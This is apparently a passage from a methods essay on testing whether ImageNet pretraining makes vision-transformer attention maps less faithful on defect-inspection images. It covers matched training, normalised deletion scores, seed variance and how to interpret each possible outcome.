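*Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) is a good example of how to set up the training. It used the same data splits, augmentation, optimiser and effective batch size for pretrained and randomly initialised networks, trained the randomly initialised ones for longer, and ran each version with three seeds. Pretraining added 2.7 points of accuracy to a ViT-B/16 and 3.4 to a convolutional network. The study did not score heatmaps, but doing so would add little work to an experiment like this.

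The learning rate is the one setting that should differ. Cedro and Chlebus used 0.001 to train from scratch and 0.00001 to fine-tune a whole pretrained network, because large steps can destroy pretrained features. But a very low rate, or one that is lower for earlier layers, keeps attention close to its ImageNet state. The researcher should try at least two schedules before concluding that pretrained attention is hard to change.

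### Matching accuracy

The from-scratch network will probably be less accurate, and that alone could raise or lower the scores of its attention maps. The best way to close the accuracy gap is to train this network for longer and tune its hyperparameters separately. Stopping the fine-tuned network early would also close the gap, but its attention would then stay closer to what it learned on ImageNet, which would change the effect being tested.

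If a gap remains, the researcher can save every network at intervals during training and plot the faithfulness score against accuracy. If the pretrained and from-scratch networks lie on a single curve, accuracy alone can explain the gap. The researcher can also compare the networks using only images that all of them classify correctly, paired so that the margins are similar relative to each network's average. These tend to be the easy images, so this check can't replace the full comparison.

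The unmatched result is also worth reporting, because a manufacturer choosing a training recipe gets its accuracy and its attention together and may not care whether higher accuracy explains the better maps.

### Training a transformer on a few thousand images

On the product photographs, the from-scratch transformer reached 55% balanced accuracy with 3,748 training images. Higher accuracy may be possible with a dataset of this size. In *Training Vision Transformers with Only 2040 Images*, Cao, Yu and Wu (2022) reached 96.7% accuracy on 102 kinds of flower without any outside data, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier result they cite. They also trained without outside data on six other datasets, which had up to 8,144 training images.

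Their method first ignores the labels and treats each training image as a class of its own. If $z_i$ is the network's output for image $i$ and $w_i$ is a learned vector for that image, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp(w_j \cdot z_i)}.$$

The network first learns to recognise each image from different crops, and from mixtures in which a piece of one image covers part of another, and is then fine-tuned on the labels as usual. Cao and colleagues call this training from scratch because it needs only the target images, but in the design above it is the target-pretrained version. This pretraining may also work better for flowers than for defects. Photographs of machine parts may be easiest to tell apart by product type or lighting, and a network can learn both while ignoring a faint scratch.

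Tuning can also improve the model trained from scratch. Bruintjes and van Gemert raised a small transformer's accuracy on a flower dataset from 12.9% to 60.7%, mostly by dropping augmentations that rotate, shear or rescale the image. The same settings lowered accuracy on Imagenette from 79.1% to 72.4%, so each dataset needs its own tuning. Jia and colleagues used random rotations on the product photographs, which may partly explain their 55% result.

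Newer recipes change how training begins. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) describes starting weights that need fewer epochs than either the usual random ones or mimetic initialisation, which gives the attention layers a structure observed in pretrained models. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) trains the network briefly on abstract, non-visual data before training it on images. All of these are worth trying if accuracy is the only goal. In a test of inherited attention, however, the main from-scratch version should use ordinary random weights, because mimetic initialisation introduces a pattern from pretrained networks and the brief training on abstract data is itself a form of pretraining.

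### A score that works across networks

Two networks can have very different deletion scores even when both maps are perfect. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Normalized AOPC* with tiny models that read four features. One model outputs 0.7 if either of the first two features is present, plus 0.3 if either of the last two is. Another adds each number only if both features in that pair are present. The table gives a simple deletion score, the average of the outputs after each removal. The best and worst orders come from the paper's results, and the random score is the average over all 24 orders.

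| Model | Best order | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 0.400 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Both features are needed | 0.075 | 0.167 | 0.350 |

Even the worst order on the second model scores better than the best order on the first. Real networks also differ in this way. On one set of reviews, the largest average drop in output from any order was about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A pretrained classifier that can recognise a defect from any of several cues would resemble the first model, so its deletion score would be high no matter how good its attention was.

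Edin and colleagues rescale each score between the worst and best that any order could achieve, and this changed which models looked most faithful. For heatmaps, a random ranking is a more useful zero point than the worst order:

$$S = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{map}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{reference}}}$$

Each $D$ is a deletion score on the same network with the same fill, and the reference is the best ranking available. A map that does no better than chance gets 0, and one that equals the reference gets 1. For rollout on the from-scratch wafer transformer, with RISE as the reference,

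$$S = \frac{0.480 - 0.221}{0.480 - 0.093} \approx 0.67.$$

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) already reports deletion and insertion as gains over a random order. Dividing these gains by the reference's gain also adjusts for how much improvement was possible on the network being tested.

Edin and colleagues use beam search to find the best order of features, extending the most promising partial orders one feature at a time. With 256 patches and five partial orders kept at each step, this takes about 163,000 forward passes per image, compared with 4,000 for RISE. A practical reference is the best of several methods, such as RISE, gradient-weighted rollout and Grad-CAM. The researcher should choose the best method on separate images, using the same list of candidates for every network. They should also run the beam search on a few dozen images to see how much better a ranking could be.

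### When the ratio misleads

The ratio is unstable when the reference barely beats a random ranking, as RISE did on two of the networks trained on product photographs. If a random ranking scores 0.80 and the reference 0.78, a map that scores 0.77 gets a ratio of 1.5 and one that scores 0.81 gets −0.5. Computing the ratio separately for each image makes this worse, so the researcher should average the deletion scores across images first and divide once.

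A weak reference also raises the attention map's ratio. Suppose that on each of two networks, a random ranking scores 0.50 and attention scores 0.30. If the reference scores 0.10 on the first network and 0.20 on the second, the ratios are 0.50 and 0.67, although attention did equally well on both. Readers need the three raw scores next to the ratio to notice this.

When RISE is the reference, each fill in the deletion test needs its own RISE maps, made with that fill.

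The ratio also can't undo saturation, so the researcher should compute the curves from margins, whose arbitrary units cancel in the ratio.

### Why seeds and fills matter more than images

A claim about pretraining applies to all the networks a training recipe could produce, so the sample size is the number of trained networks. With the deletion scores of the three wafer transformers as the sample, the 95% interval is about 0.16 to 0.26, more than twice as wide as the interval Jia and colleagues got by resampling images. The significance tests by Cedro and Chlebus also understate the uncertainty, because they treat 600 images from three networks as independent results.

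If scores in both versions vary across seeds as much as they did for those three, training three networks per version would estimate the difference in deletion scores to within about 0.045, and training five would estimate it to within 0.029. From-scratch networks may vary more. In one of Cedro and Chlebus's tests, ResNet-50's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.07 across seeds without pretraining and almost none with it. Failed runs belong in the results because how often each recipe fails is part of the comparison.

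A different fine-tuning seed changes the new head's initial weights and the order of the training images, but every fine-tuned network still starts from the same ImageNet checkpoint. The spread across seeds therefore doesn't include variation from pretraining, and a claim about ImageNet pretraining in general requires more than one checkpoint.

The comparison should use at least two fills with different weaknesses, because the choice of a single fill can decide the result, as the blur test on wafer maps showed. For wafer maps, the value of a passing die and attention masking are a reasonable pair, with zeros as an optional third for comparison with the audit. The researcher should choose the fills before seeing any scores.

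Picard and colleagues suggest that an image made only of fill should give every class nearly the same score. The researcher should check this separately for each network.

### What each outcome would mean

Before the experiment, the researcher should decide how large a difference in the normalised score would matter, for example 0.1. A statistically non-significant difference may only mean that the experiment used too few seeds. In the table, "equal" means that the interval for the difference lies within that limit, and "lower" or "higher" means that the result holds with both fills.

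| Result for attention rollout | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned is lower than from-scratch, and target-pretrained equals from-scratch | ImageNet pretraining leaves attention less aligned, as the audit suggested |
| Fine-tuned and target-pretrained are both lower than from-scratch | An earlier training stage has this effect even without ImageNet |
| Fine-tuned is lower, but not at the same accuracy | The difference in accuracy is a sufficient explanation |
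| Fine-tuned equals from-scratch, and both are far below 1 | Rollout leaves out too much of the network, whatever the starting weights |
| Fine-tuned equals from-scratch, and both are near 1 | Inherited attention is not a problem on this dataset |
| Fine-tuned is higher than from-scratch | Pretraining improves alignment here |
| On the fine-tuned classifier, the frozen network's map does as well as the classifier's own | Fine-tuning has not brought attention closer to the new decision |
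| The order of the versions changes with the fill, or the reference barely beats chance | The test cannot decide |

A result on wafer maps would not show whether the same is true for photographs, which are more like ImageNet images. Repeating the experiment on the product photographs would require a much better from-scratch network than the one in the audit.

### What to do when a map fails

An engineer usually has one fine-tuned classifier and wants to know whether its heatmaps are good enough to show inspectors. A heatmap is not good enough if it ranks patches no better than a random shuffle or the average heatmap over all images.

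The test may be flawed, so the engineer should first classify the blank image and score a few other maps. If no map beats a random ranking, the engineer should try a different fill next. If gradient-weighted rollout or RISE does well where plain attention fails, inspectors should see that map instead.

Jia and colleagues recommend deciding what the heatmap is for before testing it. A map that fails the deletion test but reliably overlaps marked defects can still help an inspector find them, as long as it isn't labeled as the reason for the classifier's decision.

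The engineer can test the decision on a disputed part by covering the suspected region with each of two fills in turn and recording the change in margin. This takes a few forward passes and needs no heatmap. If the part has two scratches, the engineer should cover them separately and then together, because either one alone may be enough for the classifier to reach its decision.

On current evidence, retraining the classifier from scratch is not a sensible fix. On the product photographs, it would have left the classifier barely more accurate than guessing, and nobody has shown that it would have improved the attention maps.
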